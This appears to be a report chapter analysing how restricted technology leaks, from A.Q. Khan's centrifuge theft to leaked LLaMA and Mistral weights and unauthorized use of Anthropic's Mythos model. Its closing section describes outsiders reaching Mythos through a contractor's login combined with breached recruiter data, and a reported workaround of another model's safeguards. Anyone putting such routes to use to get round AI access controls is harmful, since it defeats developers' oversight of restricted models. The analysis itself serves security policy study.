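Even at the later date, there was still time to limit the damage. In 1977 Khan wrote from Pakistan to ask Veerman for photographs of secret equipment, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. Veerman later told the security service that a director had asked for the letter and suggested burning it, because it would be dangerous for the company if the police saw it. FDO applied to dismiss Veerman that October, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority eventually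 found it plausible that his reports had played a part in his dismissal. Prosecutors also investigated FDO for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request.

The Dutch authorities did not tell the other two governments. Britain asked for a report in April 1979 after reading allegations in the press, and received a full one in October. Lamont said the Dutch had given no satisfactory explanation for the delay. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had called the debate, thought Britain had missed a chance to act because of it. Pakistan had been trying to buy inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors but also have ordinary industrial uses. Dalyell alleged that a dummy company in Swansea had bought some from a British manufacturer and shipped them out. Britain put the relevant types under export control in October 1978, two years after a Dutch security officer had heard Veerman's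 account. British officials could see the purchases but had not heard from the Dutch about the man behind them, even though the partners shared the technology.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in the mid-1970s and later prime minister, offered another explanation. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he says he learned in 1975 that Khan was stealing secrets, and that American intelligence asked the Dutch to leave him free so it could follow him. If so, the failure was a decision to watch a spy for too long, which better vetting would not have changed. Lubbers spoke some thirty years later, and his memory alone can't settle whether the Americans made such a request.

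An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. A count of convictions would therefore omit him, along with most of the wartime atomic spies.

### From one customer to four

Dalyell divided what Khan had learned into theory, metallurgical technique, and the names of firms that sold the parts. He thought the names might be the most important, since Pakistan had a tiny industrial base and could not make the components itself. Pakistani agents kept buying in Europe for years. *Department of State Telegram 287763 to Embassy Bonn* (1985) concerns their attempts to get aluminum tubes for centrifuges from West German suppliers.

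Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon around 1990 and tested one in 1998. It also had help that involved no theft, including enriched uranium and a bomb design from China. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), Pakistan itself transferred nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from 1987 to 2002. In February 2004 Khan confessed to sales to all three, but he said they took place between 1986 and 1993. The P-1, a Pakistani centrifuge, reached at least Iran and Libya, and specialists think some of its parts resemble those of the 4-M centrifuge.

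Whether these sales were leaks depends on who authorized them. If Khan sold the designs behind his government's back, he was an insider leaking for a second time. If the army or the government approved, the sales were state policy. Kroenig counts them as transfers by Pakistan. The question remains in dispute because Pakistan's president placed Khan under house arrest, which kept American and international investigators from questioning him. The distinction hardly matters to the three governments that signed the Treaty of Almelo, because they lost their say in 1975 over who could receive centrifuge technology, and Khan and Pakistan made that decision afterward.

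### A reactor that nobody stole

India reached its first nuclear explosion without stealing any of the main technology. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, known as CIRUS, to the Indian atomic center at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction. CIRUS started up in 1960. Like all reactors fuelled with natural uranium, it produced plutonium. India built its own plant nearby to extract the plutonium, with the help of published American methods and training in American laboratories.

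India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The agreement did not provide for Canadian inspectors at Trombay, because it predated the system of international inspection. On May 18, 1974, in the Rajasthan desert, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada regarded this as a breach and ended its nuclear cooperation. Fifteen supplier states, including the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. This was the "London group" that Dalyell wanted to strengthen five years later.

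Vetting could not have prevented this. Every Indian scientist at Trombay had authorized access and worked loyally for a government that had changed its aims or had kept its options open from the start. The technology spread even though the per-person leak rate was zero. India's test also led to the leak at Almelo by prompting Khan to write to Pakistan's prime minister and offer his services.

### Do recipients of help build more bombs?

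CIRUS is one case, and other countries received similar reactors without making a weapon. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries over several decades. They disagree about how nuclear help affects the spread of weapons, partly because they count different things as help.

Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that civilian nuclear help trains people and builds equipment that a weapons program also needs. This makes a bomb cheaper, and a leader who later feels threatened is more likely to try to build one. Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to begin weapons programs and to complete them, and that this held even for training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

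Kroenig counted only what he calls sensitive assistance: help with designing a weapon, significant amounts of bomb-grade material, or help in building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He excluded research and power reactors. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25%, acquired nuclear weapons in that period, compared with six of the roughly 144 other countries in his data, or 4%. A fourth recipient, North Korea, acquired them in 2006.

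Those percentages ignore differences between the countries, so Kroenig used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the risk of an event in a given year for countries that have not yet experienced it. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, form of government and trade, he found that sensitive assistance raised the yearly risk of acquiring weapons by 711%, or to about eight times the risk without it. His standard error implies a 95% range from about 2.3 to 28 times. The range is unavoidably wide because there were only nine acquisitions, and the calculation probably understates the uncertainty. It is fairly certain that assistance raises the risk, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

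The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, also gives its members technical help. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries that received its technical aid on the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Aid in fields such as medicine or farming did not raise the same concern.

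In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries building or running nuclear power stations were not significantly more likely to start a weapons program. Among countries that had a weapons program, those with power stations were not significantly more likely to succeed in building a bomb. Miller accepts that a power program makes building a bomb technically easier, but he thinks it also makes it politically harder. The country buys from foreign firms year after year, which gives intelligence agencies a source of information, and its reactors are usually under inspection. It also has more to lose from sanctions once its electricity depends on imported fuel and parts.

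| Study | Help or activity counted | Effect on the risk of nuclear weapons | Does CIRUS count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian nuclear cooperation agreements | Higher for starting and for finishing a program | Yes |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, bomb material, enrichment and plutonium plants | About eight times higher for acquiring weapons | No |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | Higher | No |
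| Miller | Building or running nuclear power stations | No significant difference | No |

All four results could be true together. Kroenig codes India as having received no sensitive assistance, so its 1974 test counts as evidence against his hypothesis. His data also omit Khan's theft because they cover only help from supplier states, and they include Pakistan because of help from France and China. The studies measure how technology spreads when governments choose to share it, so they contain very little information about leaks.

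### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppliers do not choose at random which states get nuclear help, and this can make the help look more effective than it is. Suppose, in a hypothetical world of 150 states, that 20 want a bomb and each of those has a 40% chance of getting one, with or without help. Suppliers help 10 of these 20 and 2 of the 130 that don't want a bomb. On average, 4 of the 12 states that received help will get the bomb (33%), as will 4 of the 138 that received none (3%). A researcher would see an elevenfold difference even though the help had no effect.

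Something like this probably happens in the real data. A country that wants a bomb asks for the technology, as Israel did when it turned to France in the 1950s. Kroenig found in a companion study that suppliers tend to help countries that share an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb. Fuhrmann likewise found that strategic interest explains most civilian agreements. In Kroenig's data, 76% of the yearly observations for countries with sensitive assistance involved a long-running rivalry, compared with 27% for the rest.

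Kroenig dealt with this by matching each country that received help with the most similar ones that did not, and the estimated increase rose above 1,200%. But matching can correct only for measured differences, and nobody has a reliable yearly measure of how badly a government wanted a bomb. His better test covered only 18 countries that already had weapons programs, all of which presumably wanted a bomb to some degree. There the increase fell to 338%, with a 95% range from almost no increase to about 17 times the risk. Perhaps half of the original effect therefore reflects who asked for help, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

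Selection can also work the other way. If suppliers refuse the countries they distrust most, nuclear help will look safer than it is. Miller's result is open to this objection, because the United States and others have pressed suppliers to avoid doubtful customers. He would reply that this pressure is part of his explanation. He suggests that power programs rarely lead to weapons partly because officials have feared they would and acted on that fear.

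Four scholars, including Kroenig, responded to Fuhrmann in print in 2010, but the exchange did not settle the matter. Alexander Montgomery raises a different doubt, arguing that recipients still struggle because designs and equipment are of limited use without tacit knowledge, the practical skill engineers gain by running the machines. Kroenig replies that suppliers can provide this skill too. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was working. If he is right, deliberate sharing can transfer much more than theft can, which would make lawful sharing the more powerful route.

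### Sharing to keep others from building

The historian John Krige, in *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (2016), describes how American governments shared technology to prevent weapons programs. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States offered Western Europe reactors, enriched fuel and help with space rockets, preferably through joint European bodies. Officials hoped that scientists and money would go into civilian projects that Americans could observe, and that countries with a guaranteed supply of American fuel would see less reason to enrich their own. Dependence on American supplies would also give the United States influence over the recipients.

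The policy had some apparent successes. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had the engineers for a weapons program but never built a bomb. France joined the same European nuclear community and tested a bomb in 1960. The first three countries were also under American military protection, however, and Kroenig's estimates suggest, with modest confidence, that an alliance with a nuclear power lowers the risk by itself. Krige's evidence from government files shows what officials intended, but it can't show how much of the restraint came from shared technology and how much from the alliance.

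The centrifuge partnership succeeded in putting West German enrichment, which worried many of the country's neighbors, under a committee that included two of them. But it also gave Khan access to the German G-2 centrifuge design. Whether such a partnership is worth its leaks depends on what the partners would have done alone. Three separate national programs would also have needed subcontractors and translators, so they could have leaked too.

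### Could Pakistan have managed alone?

Another objection is that technology this old spreads with or without help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that exporters could control. Fourteen of the countries obtained centrifuges with what he calls a minimum of technical and human resources, as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In his view, lack of access to the technology stopped being a real obstacle in the 1970s and 1980s, because states became more capable while the machine stayed the same. He recommends paying more attention to why governments want weapons.

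Kroenig's cases suggest the opposite. Iraq tried from 1981 to 1991 to enrich uranium by several methods, including centrifuges, and failed repeatedly. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help in the 1960s, but both refused, and it never got the bomb. Neither case refutes Kemp, whose claim is about what a competent program can do with a simple design. Iraq faced sabotage, bombing and finally a war, and Egypt may have lost interest, so both may have failed at something within their reach.

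If Kemp is right, a leak of centrifuge designs mainly saves time, but that still mattered a lot for Pakistan. Khan came home in 1975, early in the period when Kemp thinks the obstacle was disappearing, with tested designs and a list of firms that would sell the parts. He could skip years of failed prototypes. Britain first imposed controls on inverters three years later, and a program that had started from nothing in 1975 might not have been ready to order inverters by then.

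Kemp's argument is also a reason to be cautious about the eightfold increase. Kroenig's data run from 1945 to 2000, and help that was decisive for China in 1958 may make much less difference to a country with modern machine tools.

### Fifty employees and three aircraft

FDO was a small part of the centrifuge project, and a modern weapon involves many more such firms. Lockheed Martin, the American company that makes the F-35 fighter, relies on well over a thousand suppliers in several countries. In October 2017 Mitchell Clarke, an official of Australia's signals intelligence agency, told a conference in Sydney that hackers had stolen about 30 gigabytes of data from one firm that worked on the aircraft. The firm was an engineering company with about 50 employees, four levels down the chain of contracts, and one person looked after all its computers. The hackers got in during July 2016 through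 a flaw in its help-desk software that the maker had fixed a year earlier. Some of its other systems still had factory passwords. The government did not find out about the theft until November.

The risk came from an unpatched program and did not depend on anyone inside the firm betraying it, so the number of people with access is a poor measure of that risk. Even at the Los Alamos rate of spying, a workforce of 50 would have about a 1.4% chance of producing a spy in a year, and this firm was of much less interest to spies than Los Alamos.

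Dividing a project among more organizations can raise the risk of a leak even if the number of people stays the same. Suppose 5,000 people work on a project, and any organization has a 1% chance each year that hackers will break in. If all 5,000 work for one company, the yearly risk is 1%. If they work for 100 firms of 50 people, the chance that hackers get into at least one firm is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The same applies to an AI developer that gives its contractors access to a restricted model. In practice, the risk would differ between organizations. One large company, like a merged AI project, would be a more valuable target, but a small firm with one computer technician is probably easier to break into.

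Australia's government described the stolen data as commercially sensitive but unclassified. The firm was near the bottom of the supply chain, so it held limited data on any one weapon. But specialist suppliers work for many customers, so the hackers stole files on the F-35, two other military aircraft, a guided-bomb kit and several Australian warships.

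## Leaked model weights: LLaMA and Mistral

Someone who copies an AI model's weights gets the finished product, whereas the hackers who broke into the Australian firm could not build an F-35 from the files they took. Weights from Meta, the owner of Facebook, leaked in 2023, and weights from the French AI developer Mistral leaked in January 2024. Both companies had given the files to selected outsiders, so the cases bear directly on whether wider access leads to leaks.

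### One file holds everything

Meta's LLaMA model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Much of what is known about the leak comes from Shawn Presser, an AI engineer who publishes as shawwn (2023) and helped spread the files. According to Presser's download notes, the four sizes totaled about 235 gigabytes, and a server in Chicago downloaded them in 98 minutes.

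Copying a file does not degrade it. The researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked copy of LLaMA with his official copy from Meta and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Distribution can also be almost free. Storage companies usually charge for each gigabyte that people download, but Presser put his copy on a service that did not, and he assumed that thousands of people downloaded it.

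Model weights are hard to compartmentalize because researchers need all of them to run or adapt a model. Meta could have shared only the smaller LLaMA models, which would have limited what could leak without making a leak less likely.

Tacit knowledge offers little protection either. LLaMA's first unauthorized users thought it performed poorly, and Presser traced the problem to Meta's text-generation program, which chose words too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition. He changed the settings and published them within days of the leak, so anyone with the weights could copy a few lines of code instead of having to work out the fix.

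Computing power remained an obstacle for a while. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, pointed out that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. But they could rent it, and one user reported running that version on a single specialized chip for $1.50 an hour.

### From the announcement to the torrent

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* announced the model on February 24, 2023. Meta would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society, under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed a download link to those it approved, according to *LLaMA*, the instructions in the model's code repository.

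A week later, on Friday, March 3, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives the poster's username as "llamanon" and puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone then asked Meta, on the company's code repository, to add the torrent link.

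Presser began downloading the torrent but did not want to wait 16 hours for it to finish. Among the files that had already arrived, he found a working link to Meta's servers, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. He shared it online, and Meta disabled it within two hours. It took him 90 minutes to put a complete copy online at his own address.

On March 6 Meta asked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to remove copies that users had uploaded, and Hugging Face complied. On March 20 a contractor working for Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice against Presser's download page (Meta, 2023). GitHub removed the page and its 402 copies, but these contained only instructions for downloading. Presser had written two weeks earlier that the torrent "isn't going anywhere," and it was still running on the computers of people who had used it.

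Meta's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the leak. A spokesperson told VICE that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that Meta still thought its way of releasing models balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Meta continued to share LLaMA with approved researchers.

On June 6 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections it had. They also asked whether the company had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers, an approach Shevlane calls structured access, and set a deadline of June 15 for a reply. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter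 but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. Meta does not seem to have replied publicly.

### An unknown leaker on a list of unknown length

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Presser doubted that it was a Meta employee, because the link in the torrent looked like one that Meta had generated for an approved applicant. He expected that Meta could find the person by searching its records for that link. It is not known whether Meta did so, because the company refused to answer The Verge's questions about the source of the leak. The 4chan username doesn't establish who leaked the files, because an approved researcher could have passed them to someone else who posted them.

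The number of people Meta had approved is also not public, although the senators asked for it and for the selection criteria. The best guide is an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, which the company began sharing in a similar way in May 2022. By late July, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 recipients in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories (Meta, 2022).

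The leak formula can show what a leak within a week would imply for lists of different lengths. Following Grimes, suppose that the chance of a leak by the seventh day was 50%. The per-person leak rate for N recipients is then

p = 1 − 0.5^(365/(7N))

| Recipients of LLaMA | Why this number | p, per year | Compared with the Los Alamos spies | Compared with American clearance holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
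| 60 | One week at the pace of OPT-175B approvals | 45% | 1,600 times | 1.3 million times |
| 668 | Everyone approved for OPT-175B by July 2022 | 5.3% | 180 times | 150,000 times |
| 4,500 | Everyone who had asked for OPT-175B by then | 0.8% | 28 times | 22,000 times |
| 50,000 | A deliberately high guess | 0.07% | 2.5 times | 2,000 times |

These rates are probably too low, because Meta had to read the applications first and few recipients could have held the weights for the whole week. If approvals came in evenly over the seven days, the rates roughly double. But the rates are based on a single event, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 27 times lower than these figures to five times higher.

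Even so, the number of recipients can't explain why the leak happened so quickly. At the rate of spying among Americans with clearances, Meta would have needed about 100 million recipients for an even chance of a leak within a week. At the Los Alamos rate, it would have needed about 125,000. The third row is the most realistic comparison, since 0.8% is close to the rate that Mansfield's survey implies for a company's industrial secrets.

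At any of the rates in the table, Meta would have had an even chance of keeping the file from leaking for ten weeks instead of one if it had given it to a tenth as many recipients. Making each recipient a tenth as likely to leak would have had the same effect, and Meta had ample scope to do that.

The people who received LLaMA had to satisfy Meta that they were researchers, but nothing suggests that Meta tried to find out whether they would keep the weights secret. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, called the vetting and safeguards minimal. Hawley was a critic who had not seen the process, but Meta has published nothing to contradict him.

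Tracing was weak as well. Meta could trace a download link to a person, but a more careful leaker would have left no link to trace. Di Ferrante's copy did not differ from the leaked one, which suggests that the files carried no individual marks. With some forethought, a recipient could have leaked LLaMA with little risk of discovery.

The penalty for leaking LLaMA was also small. An American who gives away classified information may go to prison, whereas a recipient who shared the weights had broken a licence. Meta's known legal steps were all against copies of the weights. Presser thought Meta would damage its standing among researchers if it pursued people for using a model it advertised as open.

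Many of the recipients may also have thought a leak would do good. Presser, who had no authorized access, estimated that the benefits of free access to LLaMA would outweigh the harm at least tenfold, and Meta described the release as "democratizing" AI. These are the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, since a list of open-science enthusiasts is likely to include someone very optimistic about the effects of a leak. A LLaMA recipient could expect at least some colleagues to approve of a leak, whereas an engineer guarding a weapon design usually has colleagues who would be horrified by one.

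### The model that did not leak

OPT-175B suggests that sharing a model's weights with many recipients does not necessarily lead to a leak. Meta chose its 668 recipients from the same research community as LLaMA's. By the time LLaMA leaked, they had held the OPT-175B weights for at least seven months, or about 400 recipient-years in total. VICE and Computing both called LLaMA the first confidential model from a major technology company to reach the public, which implies that OPT-175B had not.

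Suppose the recipients of both models leaked at the same yearly rate r. If LLaMA had N recipients, the chance of a LLaMA leak within a week and no OPT-175B leak in 400 recipient-years is

(1 − e^(−7rN/365)) × e^(−400r)

If LLaMA had 668 recipients, this chance is at most about 1% for any r. The maximum rises to 7% with 4,500 recipients and 42% with 50,000. So unless Meta approved tens of thousands of people in a week, LLaMA's recipients were probably much more likely to leak than OPT-175B's.

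Meta may have screened applicants for its earlier model, OPT-175B, more carefully than applicants for LLaMA. It checked each OPT-175B request by hand and gave priority to people with publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. It described its checks for LLaMA in less detail.

The models also differed in how much outsiders wanted them. OPT-175B had 175 billion parameters, and by Presser's account a model of that size usually needed a server with eight specialized chips. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version ran on one chip, and Meta claimed that it beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on several tests. Few 4chan users could have used OPT-175B. If this difference mattered, p would depend on how much strangers valued the secret, as it seems to have done at Los Alamos.

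The 400 recipient-years without a known leak of OPT-175B provide some evidence about public leaks but almost none about private ones. Reporters can count the cases in which a recipient posts weights on a message board. If a recipient quietly gives a copy to a friend or a foreign laboratory, the owner still has the original and may notice nothing.

### An employee of a customer

Mistral's leaked model had gone to far fewer recipients than LLaMA. In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan without explanation, and users argued over whether Mistral had planted it. On January 31 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, Dataconomy (2024) reported. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly" to start work with "a few selected customers".

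According to The Decoder, early tests by users put the leaked model level with or ahead of Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly, despite the leaked model's age. In one test it beat every language model except GPT-4. The leaked copy was also quantized, meaning that someone had replaced the long numbers in the weights with shorter ones, as VentureBeat explains. Quantizing shrinks the file so that it runs on cheaper machines. A leaker can use it to make a model more useful to strangers than the version he received.

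Mistral had not hired the leaker and may never have heard of them before the leak. Khan had gained access to the centrifuge designs in a similar way. Mistral's list had only a few customers, but any of their employees who could open the folder could have leaked the weights.

Mensch did not say how many that was. If five customers each had ten such employees, 50 people had access. They could have had the model for at most about six and a half months, because Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Under the 50% rule, the leak then implies a p of at least 2.5% a year, between the second and third rows of the LLaMA table. If 500 people had access, p falls to about 0.26%, still nine times the Los Alamos rate. The two leaks are consistent with roughly one recipient in a hundred per year leaking weights shared under ordinary commercial or academic terms. Like Grimes's figure, this one is likely to be too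 high for weights in general, because both cases became known through the leaks themselves.

Mensch also said that Mistral had watermarked the copy, putting an identifying mark in it. It isn't clear whether the mark led the company to the customer. The mark did not prevent the leak and could not undo it, but customers who know that Mistral can trace a copy have more reason to watch their staff. Mensch probably weakened that incentive by announcing no lawsuit and treating the leak as an excess of enthusiasm.

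### What people did with LLaMA

Programmers adapted LLaMA quickly. The software developer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on his own laptop, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Dozens of open language models already existed, but Willison thought that none had been both capable and easy to run at home, as he wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose open release had led people to build many new tools around it. By May, according to *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023), training had become much faster and the models were small enough to create on a laptop. Schneier and Waldo credited the leak, but it is hard to separate its effects from those of the authorized release.

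Stanford University had Meta's approval to use the LLaMA weights for Alpaca, the best-known early model derived from LLaMA, as VentureBeat noted, though people often list Alpaca among the consequences of the leak. The Stanford researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA further to follow instructions. They published their recipe but held back Alpaca's own weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. They took down their public demonstration soon after launch because it gave false answers and cost too much to run.

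Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built the most notorious early product, a Discord chatbot based on LLaMA, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, the misuse came from wider authorized access, and preventing leaks by approved recipients would not have stopped it.

Documented harm from the leaked copy is scarce. Within days of the leak, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan told The Verge that there did not seem to be any documented cases of malicious use of language models. They did not count students' cheating or spam websites, because the people responsible did not intend harm. Their comments came too early for evidence about LLaMA in particular.

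The senators' letter three months later is more informative. The senators wanted to show that the leak was dangerous, but the only actual uses of LLaMA they could cite were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca's wrong answers. They also showed that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son asking for money, which OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to do. A fraudster could use LLaMA this way, but nobody knows how many did. Nobody can tell from a scam message which model wrote it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the leak did little harm.

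Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried less about LLaMA than about the models that would follow. He argued that nobody fully knows what such models can do, so each new one in circulation gives people another chance to find a dangerous ability. Anthropic sells access to its models without releasing their weights, so the argument also suits its business. Presser partly agreed. People had raised similar alarms in 2019 about GPT-2, an OpenAI model that did no great damage, but he thought free access to models might become dangerous within the next ten years.

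Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the leak had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all", because malicious people could get it while the general public still had no lawful access. A licence still bound Stanford's researchers but had no effect on anyone who ignored it, so keeping official restrictions in place after a leak mainly hinders the people who obey them.

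### Llama 2

Meta removed most of those restrictions less than five months after the leak. In June, a week after the senators' letter, reports appeared that the company was preparing a version for commercial use. It released Llama 2 on July 18, and most businesses could use the weights for free. Organizations with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, which Fortune (2023) read as a way to shut out large rivals. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in about a week.

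The leak does not seem to have forced Meta to open its models. Meta sent takedown notices in March, which suggests that it had not given up on controlling the weights. The leak may have made openness look less risky, because Meta had seen its weights spread widely without any obvious disaster. But Meta was already known as the most open of the large technology companies, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist regarded open models as key to its commercial success, so it might well have released Llama 2 the same way without the leak.

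## Restricted AI models reached without a copy of the weights

Meta distributed LLaMA by sending out its weights, so it could not cut off access once a copy leaked. Developers who want to keep the ability to cut off access choose structured access, leaving the weights on their own servers or those of a cloud company they trust. They can then add many more customers without sending anyone the weights.

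A restricted model's capabilities can spread even if nobody copies its weights. Someone the developer never approved may get a working account and use the model for as long as the account lasts, or someone may distill the model and keep the result even after the developer closes the account. Using a model through a borrowed or fraudulent account is a leak. A customer who distills a model through a genuine account breaks the terms of service but doesn't give an outsider access, so the technology spreads without a leak.

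### A contractor's login

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered use of the model through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but did not offer the weights.

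About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord channel, and one of them did contract work for Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group combined that person's credentials with information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. The group asked Mythos for harmless things, such as simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

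Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic does not seem to have published any later findings, so the public account still rests mainly on one news report. The statement's wording suggests that the company may have learned of the group from journalists. The group still had access when the story appeared, after two weeks of regular use. If nobody had talked to Bloomberg, this leak might never have become public, and similar leaks may have gone unreported.

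*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, as saying that "It was bound to happen", because thousands of people at some 40 companies probably had access and each addition made a leak more likely. The leak formula partly supports him. Many of the partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement. If 5,000 people had access for three weeks, and each leaked at 0.8% a year, the most realistic of the rates that the LLaMA leak implied, the chance of at least one leak would be about 90%. At the rate for Americans with security clearances, the chance would be about one in 10,000. Employees of large companies with good security departments probably leak at a rate somewhere in between.

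The group got in with a login belonging to someone who worked for Anthropic through a contractor. Nobody has reported that an employee of Apple, Cisco or any other partner took part. The login's owner would presumably have had it even if there had been no partners, so cutting the partner list from 50 organizations to ten would not have kept the group out. That person was an insider at Anthropic but apparently had no approval to use Mythos.

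The announcement may have mattered more than the list, since the group learned from it that there was something worth finding. Even this is doubtful, because Fortune had already revealed the model's existence after a security lapse left details of it in a database that anyone could open.

The group that reached Claude Mythos needed both a contractor's login and data from Mercor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the break-in at Mercor to a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM, and repeats an allegation that LiteLLM's own trouble began with fake security credentials from another company, Delve. The hackers allegedly took about four terabytes from Mercor, and Meta paused its contracts with the firm. Anthropic could have vetted every partner perfectly and still have been exposed through a tool that a different company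 had chosen. The 50-person Australian firm that lost F-35 data was a similarly obscure part of a much larger project. Needing both the login and the data should have made the group less likely to succeed, but it gave little protection because the Mercor data had already leaked.

### From 50 organizations to 200

In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more firms access, partly because it feared that new users would limit the government's own access. Officials including the AI adviser David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The National Security Agency was already a user.

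This objection to wider access has little to do with leaks and does not really apply to copies of the weights. Copying a file takes almost no resources from its owner, but each request to a hosted model occupies chips for a while, so its users compete with one another. The reporting also mentions security concerns about what Mythos can do, but The Decoder's account does not link the refusal to the Discord group.

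On June 2, after several weeks of work with partners and the US government, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organizations, twice as many as the White House had turned down. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Some ran power, water, hospitals or communications, and many maintained software that other organizations rely on. The Indian newspaper Mint, citing the Financial Times, names Samsung, the payments network Swift, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO among them. NATO counts as one organization but has 32 member states, so a list of 200 names can include many more governments and people than its length suggests.

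Anthropic argued that limiting access to a small group would soon stop working. It expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within six to 12 months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. Hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would then probably need such tools for defense. If that forecast is right, a leak of Mythos does less harm each month, because others will soon develop the same ability independently. In the meantime, a water company without the tool remains exposed. The forecast came from a company that sells the tool, though Anthropic also said that no developer it knew of yet had safeguards good enough for general release.

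Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second of which was sold to the public. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed on, which would include Mythos Preview. The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported on June 27 that select organizations were getting Mythos back.

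Anthropic thus withdrew a product available to hundreds of millions of people on the day the order arrived, whereas Meta could not get a file removed from a message board. The same power to cut off access left the foreign participants dependent on another country's government. The order also restricted access by nationality, which would have stopped the April breach only if the contractor had been a foreigner.

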